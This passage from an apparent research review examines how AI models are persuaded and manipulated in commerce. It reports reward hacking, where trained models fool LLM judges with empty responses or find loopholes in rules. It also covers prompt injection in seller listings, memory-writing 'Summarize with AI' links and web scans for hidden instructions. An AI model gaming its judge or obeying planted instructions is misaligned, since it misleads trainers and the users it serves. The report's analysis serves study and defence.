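The simulated customers can't be a representative sample of shoppers, because they include film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They read two pitches for the same product, without the product description, and never found out whether the product was any good. The writer therefore faced no penalty for a false claim, as in cheap talk. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to spot and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the misconduct.

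The paper also tested sales pitches from Llama, trained with text feedback, on people. The participants preferred the trained writer's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The paper's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but 38 people made them about 49 products, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. It is still good evidence that a writer trained on a machine's approval can become more persuasive to people. However, it doesn't show that people tolerate false claims, because the participants, like the simulated customers, had no way to check the pitches.

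El and Zou argue that the simulation may become more realistic as AI agents do more of the shopping, because more real buyers will then be language models, like the simulated ones. That is plausible, but a deployed agent would usually compare different products, with prices and reviews, and might run on a model that the writer never trained against. The simulation does not test whether a trained writer can persuade a buyer to choose a worse product over a better one.

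Cost is unlikely to stop producers from trying, because each training run took only one or two hours on a single high-end chip. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini as a writer through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Winning approval with an empty answer

A trained writer model may learn to win over a machine audience without writing anything persuasive. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every question. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares answers, even after the test's correction for length. The researchers designed the response to fool the judge, so the result shows that such responses exist but not that ordinary training would find them.

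*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to exploit its LLM judge while being trained to solve problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each response matched a reference answer. Partway through training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, but the judge kept marking these responses correct.

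Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of problems. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
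| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained to judge answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (the same, with extra training examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These figures are a problem for anyone who trains a model on a judge's verdicts. Even a judge that is only occasionally fooled can mislead training, because the writer model will repeat whatever worked. The judges tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but larger judges were not always harder to fool. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more empty responses than the 7-billion-parameter one.

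Zhao and colleagues built a repaired judge, Master-RM, by adding 20,000 examples to the 160,000 that an earlier team had used to train Multi-sub RM. Each new example was the opening sentence of a longer solution, labelled as wrong. Master-RM agreed with human verdicts about as well as before (0.90 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

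Other repairs had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the average rate for the larger Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the smaller one from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference answer, cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. Defending against the known phrases isn't enough, since *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) automatically found new short responses that fooled six open models more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 tests.

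A product ranker has a different task from these judges. It compares several pages with real content and has no reference answer, so an empty listing probably wouldn't beat a full one. But the null model did win head-to-head comparisons, and training a writer against a ranker would also search automatically for that ranker's weaknesses.

### When each loophole gets a new rule

Operators can also respond by banning each trick once they find it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar approach in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a model to score well under 72 sets of simulated regulations, including one about social media engagement. Whenever the model found a loophole, the program added a rule to close it, and training continued. The model kept finding new loopholes, and they became increasingly subtle.

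Some of the rules were real regulations with their historical corrections removed. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that those corrections had closed, while searching without training found up to 54%. This gain from training is smaller than in the paper's most dramatic example, where the trained model's engagement score was 25 times that of repeated prompting. The model may also have read about some of the loopholes before the experiment.

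The comparison with writing for machine readers is loose, because the reward came from a simulator that worked out a plan's consequences, and the model had nobody to persuade. But a spam policy, like these regulations, has to describe forbidden behaviour in words. A writer model trained on a ranker's approval, and penalised for breaking the written policy, would have an incentive to look for tactics the policy doesn't mention.

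## Shopping agents in choice experiments and simulated markets

The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* chose between two pitches for one product based only on the pitches. A shopping agent also sees prices, ratings, badges and a page layout, and a better description may have little effect by comparison. Researchers separate these influences with *choice experiments*, a method from economics and marketing. They randomly vary the features of several products, let the agent buy one, and estimate how much each feature changes the probability of a purchase.

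### Randomising a shop page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to pick something that would suit a typical person, then puts one product in its basket.

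For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and randomly gave some products a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop). Because the tags are random, tagged products are no better on average than the others, so any difference in sales comes from the tag.

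They then fitted a *conditional logit* model, which gives each product on a page a utility:

U = position effect + tag effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The product effect covers whatever stays the same across pages, such as the brand. The probability that the agent buys a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all eight. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag is 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or 2.89. A product the model buys 10% of the time has odds of 10 to 90. The tag raises the odds to 28.9 to 90, so the model buys the product 24.3% of the time.

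The model assumes that a product takes its extra sales from all its rivals in proportion to their previous sales, a restriction that *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) also notes. In practice, a discount on one cheap stapler would probably take more sales from other cheap staplers than from expensive ones.

### Position, badges and ratings

Allouah and colleagues ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their coefficients imply the sales shares below for eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

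| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second column | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third column | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, fourth column | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Whole bottom row | 22.7% | 26.0% | 41.5% |

All three agents favour the top row, but not the same position within it, so a seller can't buy one position that works for every agent. A model update can also change the preference. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced the preview with the official release.

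The next table shows the same model's estimates of how often an agent would buy a product after one change, if it originally bought the product 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Costs 10% less | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Has twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Has a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
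| Gets an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Advertising can still work despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" tag, because a seller who pays usually also gets a better position. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the benefit of moving up a row is much larger than the tag's penalty.

For all three agents, a 0.1-star increase in rating raises sales more than a 10% discount does. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rises by that much could charge 67% more and sell just as often. This creates an incentive to fake reviews.

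A small difference in rating can outweigh position. By the logit estimates, an extra quarter of a star makes up for being in the bottom row when Claude is the shopper, while about half as much is enough with GPT-4.1 and about a quarter as much with Gemini. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates an agent that gives position eight to ten times the weight of differences in quality and price. It bases this on the 77% of sales that go to the top row with Claude, but that figure is for identical products, so it can't show how position compares with quality.

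These estimates are averages over pages on which many things differ at once, and they don't carry over well to simpler choices. When one product is rated a tenth of a star higher and is otherwise identical to the rest, the logit model implies that GPT-4.1 would pick it about a quarter of the time. In an actual test, GPT-4.1 picked it about 85% of the time, so it still missed the best option about 15% of the time. When the best option had a slightly lower price instead of a higher rating, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time.

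Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. It also remained when the agents got a plain ranked list of product data with no images, so the bias doesn't come from how they read screenshots.

### From a choice probability to sales

Allouah and colleagues also gave one seller an agent. They let the buying agent shop 200 times and recorded each product's share of purchases. The seller's agent, a language model, was then given the page and all the sales figures, and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer, under instructions not to invent features. The buying agent then shopped another 200 times, with the products in the same sequence of shuffled positions.

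The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, the change wasn't statistically significant. The other six, with gains of 9 to 24 points, account for about nine tenths of the total gain. A rewrite therefore costs a seller little and usually has no detectable effect, but it occasionally raises market share substantially.

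Even the smallest of these average gains can matter. If agents like Claude made 10,000 purchases a month in a category and 1,000 went to one seller, a gain of 2.69 percentage points would raise that seller's share from 10% to 12.69% and its sales from 1,000 to 1,269, or 27%. Under the logit model, the seller would have to cut its price by about 15% to get the same result. If agents made only 2,000 of the 10,000 purchases and people ignored the new wording, the seller's sales would rise by 54, or about 5%.

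In either case, the seven rivals lose exactly what the seller gains. The experiment doesn't show whether buyers ended up with better products. It also let only one seller rewrite, and Allouah and colleagues say the gains could shrink or grow if several did.

### What a sentence is worth in money

Counting how often agents choose a product understates the effect of the strongest claims. If agents already choose the product with a claim 98 times out of 100 over an otherwise equal rival, a stronger claim can add only two more choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoid this problem by raising the price of the product with the claim until agents choose it only half the time. If agents choose it 60% of the time when it costs 8% more than its rival and 40% of the time when it costs 12% more, the claim is worth about 10% of the price.

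In 113,472 trials, agents chose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications. The claims tested included an expert's recommendation, "only a few left in stock" and various numbers of satisfied customers. For six kinds of claim, agents chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so these claims seem about equally effective if only choices are counted. But their monetary value to the agents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from $2.40 to $32 on a $150 pair of headphones.

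The "Overall Pick" tag had a much larger effect in ACES, where it allowed price rises of 65% to 138%. The shop awards that tag, so an agent has some reason to trust it more than a seller's own claim. Prices also stood out more in the later study, which showed two matching products that differed only in price and the claim. An agent choosing among eight different products, as in ACES, has more reasons to pay extra for one.

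An agent that always picks the first of two matching products will choose the one with the claim exactly half the time once researchers balance the order, so it will appear indifferent to the claim. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel, therefore requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its choices count as preferences.

Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which tested newer models on information search rather than shopping, suggests that biases may now depend heavily on the model. It detected no confirmation bias in Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but found effects of more than 40 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6. If shopping biases vary as much, the ACES figures are a poor guide to any particular agent now in use, although they still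 show what a shop or developer should measure.

### Agents on both sides of the market

In ACES, the agent chooses from products listed on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets in which sellers have agents too. A buyer's agent searches for businesses and messages them. The sellers' agents answer questions and make priced offers, and the buyer's agent pays for one. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of each market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

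The Microsoft-led team measured each purchase by

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the customer gets every item and amenity they asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The order is worth $22 to them, so if they pay $10 at a restaurant that meets the request, their utility is $12. If they pay $10 at a restaurant without music, fit is 0 and their utility is −$10. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of all the customers' utilities.

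The team compared the agents with simpler methods. One picks a restaurant at random from those that serve the right dishes, and another picks the cheapest of these without checking amenities. The leading commercial models beat both, even when they had to write their own search queries. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, which removed the hardest part of the search.

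Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists bring in more unsuitable sellers, whose offers may arrive first.

### The first offer usually wins

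Agents strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when choosing contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

By contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini. GPT-4.1 had strongly favoured the top left corner in ACES, so position bias seems to depend on the shopping process as well as the model. An agent that can message several businesses before it pays has less reason to choose the first one listed.

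Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The test of search order used three identical businesses. If the test of offers did too, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one, and the result shows that agents choose the fastest of several equal sellers, but not that they would choose a fast, bad seller over a slow, good one. There is still a danger, because an agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't compare the two. Sellers would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies.

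### Resistance to manipulation

The team also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some made up credentials or large numbers of happy customers, and others tried to scare the agent away from competitors. Two other versions of the text used prompt injection, one with a plain command and one with a false emergency about rival businesses.

| Buyer's model | Invented credentials, popularity or fears | Prompt injection |
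|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the false emergency, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often sent it all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often sent it all the payments |
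| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

An agent can look safe because it is incompetent, as the last row shows. In the runs the researchers checked by hand, Qwen3-14B stopped before paying, criticised its own mistakes while still making them, or bought too much with no criteria for choosing.

The first row is more worrying because Sonnet 4.5 ignored every trick in the test but was also among the models most biased toward the first offer to arrive. A seller would gain nothing by making a false claim to it but could gain a lot from a faster server, which a filter for manipulative text would not flag.

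### A taste for machine-written text

A seller may not need to make any claim to sway a shopping agent. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and presented each pair in both orders. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list, so both versions drew on the same facts.

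The researchers also asked 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, to choose without knowing who had written what. If models preferred the machine's text only because it was better, people should prefer it about as often.

| Item | Author of the machine text | People chose the machine text | Models chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
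| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, the gap between the models and the people is too large to dismiss, though six people can't represent shoppers in general. The people could also say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. If no-preference answers count against the machine text, the human figures are too low. For films, the two groups mostly agree. The writing model had only each film's title and year to work from, so the two summaries may differ in content as well as style.

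The models' preference for machine-written text may be even stronger than it looks. Suppose a model picks whichever text comes first 80% of the time and chooses by content the other 20%, picking the machine-written text in 90% of those cases. Averaged over both orders, it will pick the machine-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model prefers its own writing. Over all three types of item, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6. Meanwhile, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. A seller therefore doesn't have to guess which agent a customer will use, because one rewrite should appeal to them all. (The data come from models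 that are now old. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, look for self-preference where employers use models to assess applicants.)

This preference rewards machine rewriting even if every seller is honest. A seller who asks a chatbot to tidy up a listing, and checks that every fact is still correct, has deceived nobody. But if agents then choose that listing 89% of the time over an identical product with a human description, the rival has a strong reason to do the same. The earlier game between identical sellers had the same incentive, but here the rewrite takes only a minute. Sellers don't need to know about the preference, since anyone who tries several descriptions and keeps the one that sells best will end up with machine prose. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what people must pay for access to a good model to avoid losing out.

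It may also make listings worse for the people who still read them. If the two GPT-4 figures for products are accurate and buyers choose between two otherwise equal products, a rewritten listing wins 89% of agents and 36% of people, so it comes out ahead overall once agents make more than about 26% of purchases. Beyond that point, sellers have a reason to use text that most of their human customers like less. Imitating machine style in E-GEO raised listings' rankings on much newer engines, so the preference may well have persisted through several generations of models.

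### What a marketplace can change

Marketplaces control the order of listings, the information sellers can show, and the timing of offers. Randomising the order is the easiest change. It gives every seller the same chance of a good position, but it doesn't help the individual buyer. If an agent always picks the top left product, shuffling eight products makes it buy one of them at random. Shuffling also discards the information in a useful ranking, and many marketplaces earn money by selling the best positions.

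Shuffling is more useful if the agent chooses more than once. If it picks the same product when the options appear in two different orders, position probably didn't determine the choice. If its answer changes, the agent can look for more information or ask the customer. The answer would change often with the models that Laurito and colleagues tested. In the 27 runs for which Żatuchin could check, the order of the texts determined a median of 40% of the choices. Each extra comparison requires another call to the model, and the price of that call is small compared with the price of a washing machine, but perhaps not compared with that of toothpaste.

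**Verified attributes** would address false claims. A shop could require the awarding body to confirm an award before displaying it, and could keep sellers from writing in the fields for ratings, return rates and stock levels. In the theory of strategic classification, this works by making false signals harder to produce. Verification wouldn't stop sellers from writing commands or flattering prose elsewhere in the listing, so the shop might also have to limit free text or rewrite all descriptions in one style. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own by a third to a half. A uniform style would also remove some of the detail that helps buyers with unusual needs.

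Verification also gives the verifier more power. When an "Overall Pick" badge can quadruple a product's sales through Gemini, the shop can decide who succeeds by choosing who gets it. Outsiders would need to know the criteria to tell a useful endorsement from one the shop gives to its most profitable products.

Waiting for several offers is the obvious response to the bias that Bansal and colleagues found. Suppose suitable sellers' asking prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12. An agent pays $10 on average if it takes the first offer, $9 if it takes the best of three, and $8.36 if it takes the best of ten, so most of the saving comes from the first few offers. The larger benefit may come from how sellers respond. If the first acceptable offer wins, a fast seller can ask for $12, but a seller that expects its offer to be compared with others has a reason to ask for less.

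The market could impose the wait by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. Showing them together matters because an agent that reads offers as they arrive might judge all of them against the first, even if it waits before choosing. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced the other side's opening offers, even though those agents were free to ignore it. The number of offers should stay small, given how badly some agents did with 100 search results.

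Training might teach agents to wait even if the market stays the same. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent with three possible buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent dealt only with the buyer who bid $10.50, and never found out that another could have paid up to $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three and watched how they reacted before choosing one to bargain with.

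## Commercial manipulation observed on the web

In most of these experiments, researchers invented the sellers or altered real listings themselves. Real companies also write for machine readers, and in 2026 security researchers, journalists and a brand-protection firm tried to count how often. Their counts show what companies attempt but provide much less evidence of the effects, because nobody can see what an assistant would have recommended otherwise.

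### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites put a "Summarize with AI" button next to an article. The button links to an assistant and includes a prompt that the assistant treats as if the reader had typed it. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies also use this prompt to instruct the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Assistants with a memory feature keep facts and preferences between conversations, so a single click could affect answers weeks later.

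Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found just over 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, including health and finance sites, recipe sites and a security vendor. Some prompts contained only a request to cite the site in future, while the most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store in its memory.

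These are attempts, and a company gains from one only if a reader clicks, the assistant saves the instruction, and the saved instruction changes a later answer. Microsoft demonstrated the first two steps with an invented website, which then appeared among the assistant's saved memories. Its figures don't cover the third step, and its example of an executive who signs a large contract based on manipulated advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

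The post argues that the scale and variety of the cases suggest the technique is already widespread. That may be true, but the post doesn't give the total number of links the researchers reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate. The sample also includes only links that somebody emailed, while most of the buttons are on web pages, so the real number could be far higher. The post adds that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations". But the search it publishes for Microsoft's security customers looks for such words, and if the researchers searched in a similar way, they would have found almost no prompts without them.

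The button gets around one of the main defences against hidden instructions. Microsoft says that Copilot distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content, so that it can treat commands on a page as untrusted. But a prompt in a link arrives as the user's own message. Search rules don't help much, because Bing can demote or delist a page for prompt injection, but the button still works for anyone who reaches the page another way. The assistant's maker can do more, for example by having the assistant ask the user before saving anything from a prompt that came with a link. Users can already inspect and delete their saved memories, though few will look without a reason.

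The 31 companies had little to lose by adding the buttons without knowing whether they work. Microsoft traced the practice to a free software package, advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", and to plug-ins that add the buttons to a website. Suppose 10,000 people read an article, 100 press the button, the assistant saves the instruction for 50 of them, five later ask it for a recommendation in that field, and the memory changes one decision. One extra customer is enough to justify installing a plug-in, though it would be a poor return on an advertising campaign. The spread of the buttons is therefore better evidence that they are cheap than that they work.

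### Hidden instructions across the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched much more of the web, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and two services that scan internet-connected servers. They looked for 3,963 telltale words and phrases and confirmed 15,387 instances of prompt injection, according to trackr.live, a technology site. The figure is a minimum, because a search for known phrasings misses new ones.

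Many of those instances can't reach most assistants because they are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. A model sees headers only if the agent's software passes them on. The researchers also tested the instructions they had found, and models rarely obeyed them in any format they tested.

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own scan. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google used an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, which included blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Most of the remaining cases looked like individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt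 Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained instructions for AI systems to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to succeed.

The most quoted result is that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is probably weak evidence about commercial manipulation, because the summary of Google's post by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists attempts to manipulate search rankings separately from data theft and destructive commands. The summary also lists helpful guidance for AI systems and traps meant to keep them away, so a page can address a machine without trying to cheat anyone. The number of malicious injections could also be small despite the rise.

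If all of Khodayari's instances came from a single monthly crawl of 2 to 3 billion pages, there would be five to eight for every million pages. Even such a low rate could still matter, because assistants don't read pages at random. One instruction on a page that an assistant retrieves for a popular shopping question matters more than thousands on abandoned blogs. Researchers could measure exposure better by collecting the pages that assistants retrieve for questions people actually ask, then searching those pages for instructions.

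This kind of scan also finds only text that looks like a command. A seller who rewrites a listing to suit a ranker leaves no such text, and in GEO-BENCH even an LLM judge missed more than two thirds of the texts rewritten in the strongest style. Every web-wide count may therefore miss the largest part of what producers do for machine readers.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Some commercial manipulation is visible without a scan because companies publish it under their own names. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, from June 2026, found at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms on the blog of Shopify, itself an e-commerce platform. Shopify always comes first, though the rivals below it vary. The design company Figma has published at least six lists that put its own products on top, and ClickUp, which makes project-management software, has published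 nearly 300. Shopify declined to comment and ClickUp did not reply. Figma told the magazine that its lists help people understand what it does and how it compares with other tools.

When a company ranks itself first on its own website, the ranking is unlikely to impress many people, and The Atlantic suggests that it is intended for chatbots. When the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online shop, ChatGPT named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings among its sources.

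This is suggestive, but it is only one answer. Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its field, and ChatGPT might well have named it first without the lists. The Atlantic says it wasn't immediately clear how the assistant had reached its recommendation, but the French magazine L'ADN, retelling the story in *Les marques manipulent ChatGPT pour apparaître dans vos résultats*, called Shopify's method "infaillible" (infallible). To measure the effect, someone would have to remove the lists from the assistant's sources and ask the same question many times.

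Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025) uses a larger sample of 26,283 source URLs. Almost 44% of the pages it classified were "best" lists, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, and about 79% of the lists that ChatGPT drew on had been updated in 2025. Neither figure shows that publishing or updating a list increases visibility. If the questions asked for the best of something, "best" lists were likely to appear among the sources anyway. And if 79% of all such lists on the web had been updated that year, recently updated lists would have had no advantage. Measuring either effect would require figures for lists that ChatGPT could have cited but didn't, and these are missing.

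The motive is easier to establish, because Shopify profits whenever an assistant recommends it, even if nobody opens the list. It can do without the visits that other sites lose to AI responses. Tom Critchlow, a former executive at the advertising network Raptive, told The Atlantic that when a Google search produces an AI response, other sites get about half their usual traffic from that search. Links from ChatGPT account for less than 0.5% of traffic across the 6,500 publishers in Raptive's network. This is disastrous for a recipe site that depends on visits.

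### Why an open list is harder to judge than hidden text

Hidden text is easy to recognize as manipulation because people can't see what the machine reads. A list in which a company ranks its own product first is harder to judge because people can see it too, and everything except the ranking may be accurate, with correct prices and fair descriptions of each product's features. Even the ranking is hard to call false, since "best" is usually an opinion. An informed reader might learn something from the list if they notice who wrote it.

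A list in which a company ranks itself first can become misleading when an assistant summarises it. On the company's blog, readers can see whose list it is and discount the first place. If an assistant turns the list into a recommendation with a small citation at the end, readers lose most of that warning and get a seller's opinion that looks like independent advice, even though the company hid nothing. The company and the assistant therefore share responsibility in a way they don't with hidden instructions, because the assistant could have said that Shopify was recommending itself.

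An assistant that just counts rankings makes the problem worse. Suppose five software companies publish lists ranking all five, and each puts itself first. One publishes 300 lists and the others publish six each. An assistant that counts every list would give the first company 300 of the 324 first places, while counting each publisher once would leave all five tied. The assistant may learn something from how the companies rank their rivals if it ignores what each writes about itself, though a company would have a reason to praise its weakest competitor.

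Google's rule against writing a page for every variant of a question depends on the pages' main purpose. Shopify's "10 Best Ecommerce Platforms for Small Business in 2026" and "11 Best Ecommerce Platforms for Your Business in 2026" look like possible violations. But Shopify could answer that people search for both phrases, and Figma's reply shows how easily a company can describe a list as customer service. The purpose is hard to judge from one list and easier to judge from three hundred, though there is no exact cutoff.

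Bing's ban on "artificially engineered language" fits these lists less well because they read like ordinary marketing. Google advises against writing specially for AI search, which is reassuring for a company unless its rivals are being cited for their own rankings, when the advice is hard to follow.

Operators could also make their assistants give these pages less weight. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* claims that this is happening. The marketing agency analysed more than 2 million citations for a fixed set of prompts and reported that citations of lists in which companies rank themselves first fell 30% in one month. The fixed set of prompts is a sensible design, but a single model update could have caused the fall, and the next could reverse it. Software can easily check whether a site ranks its owner first, but if assistants start to discount such sites,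 companies will have a reason to place the same lists on sites that appear independent.

### How little producers can learn from the answers

A company that publishes a list can ask assistants the same question before and after to see whether they recommend the company more often, but their answers vary anyway. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks brands in AI answers, had 600 volunteers put a dozen questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Across the 2,961 answers, the recommended brands, their order and their number all varied widely, according to the trade magazine Communicate. Only part of this variation came from the assistants' randomness, because the volunteers worded the questions themselves, as real customers do. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Fishkin and O'Donnell say that neither of them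 is a data scientist.

Other tests kept the wording fixed. In tests by the marketing agency Fractl, reported by ConsumerAffairs, about half of the suggested brands changed when the same question was asked again. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five brands that share two have an index of 25%, because they contain eight different brands. ChatGPT scored 27.8%, which for lists of equal length means that just over two fifths of the brands appear again, close to Fractl's result.

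The index was 31.2% for answers that ChatGPT gave from its training data and 14.4% for answers based on a web search. At 14.4%, only about a quarter of the brands recur. Producers have the best chance of changing the search-based answers, because a new page can affect an assistant quickly only through search, but those answers also give them the noisiest feedback.

Because of the noise, a company must collect a very large number of answers to detect a small gain. Suppose an assistant names the company in 30% of its answers to a question. The table shows roughly how many answers the company needs both before and after an edit, in each case, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level.

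| Rate after the edit | Gain in percentage points | Answers needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 90 |
| 40% | 10 | 350 |
| 35% | 5 | 1,370 |
| 32% | 2 | 8,400 |

In the ACES experiments, a rewritten product description gained an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude did the shopping. A company starting at 30% would need more than 4,000 answers before the edit, and again after it, to detect a gain of that size. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but the assistant's developer may update the model before the company has collected all the answers.

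Few producers will go to such lengths, which creates an opportunity for people who sell visibility. Suppose a tool has 20 clients, each named in 30% of answers. If each client makes an edit that has no effect, and the tool asks 20 questions before the edit and 20 after, the change it reports for a client will have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. On average, the luckiest of the 20 will appear to gain 27 points, nearly doubling its visibility. A seller could publish that client's result as a case study without fabricating anything. This is regressional Goodhart, because the seller is selecting the result most inflated by chance. Clients who buy a tool after an unusually bad reading will also tend to see an improvement, because the next reading is likely to be closer to normal.

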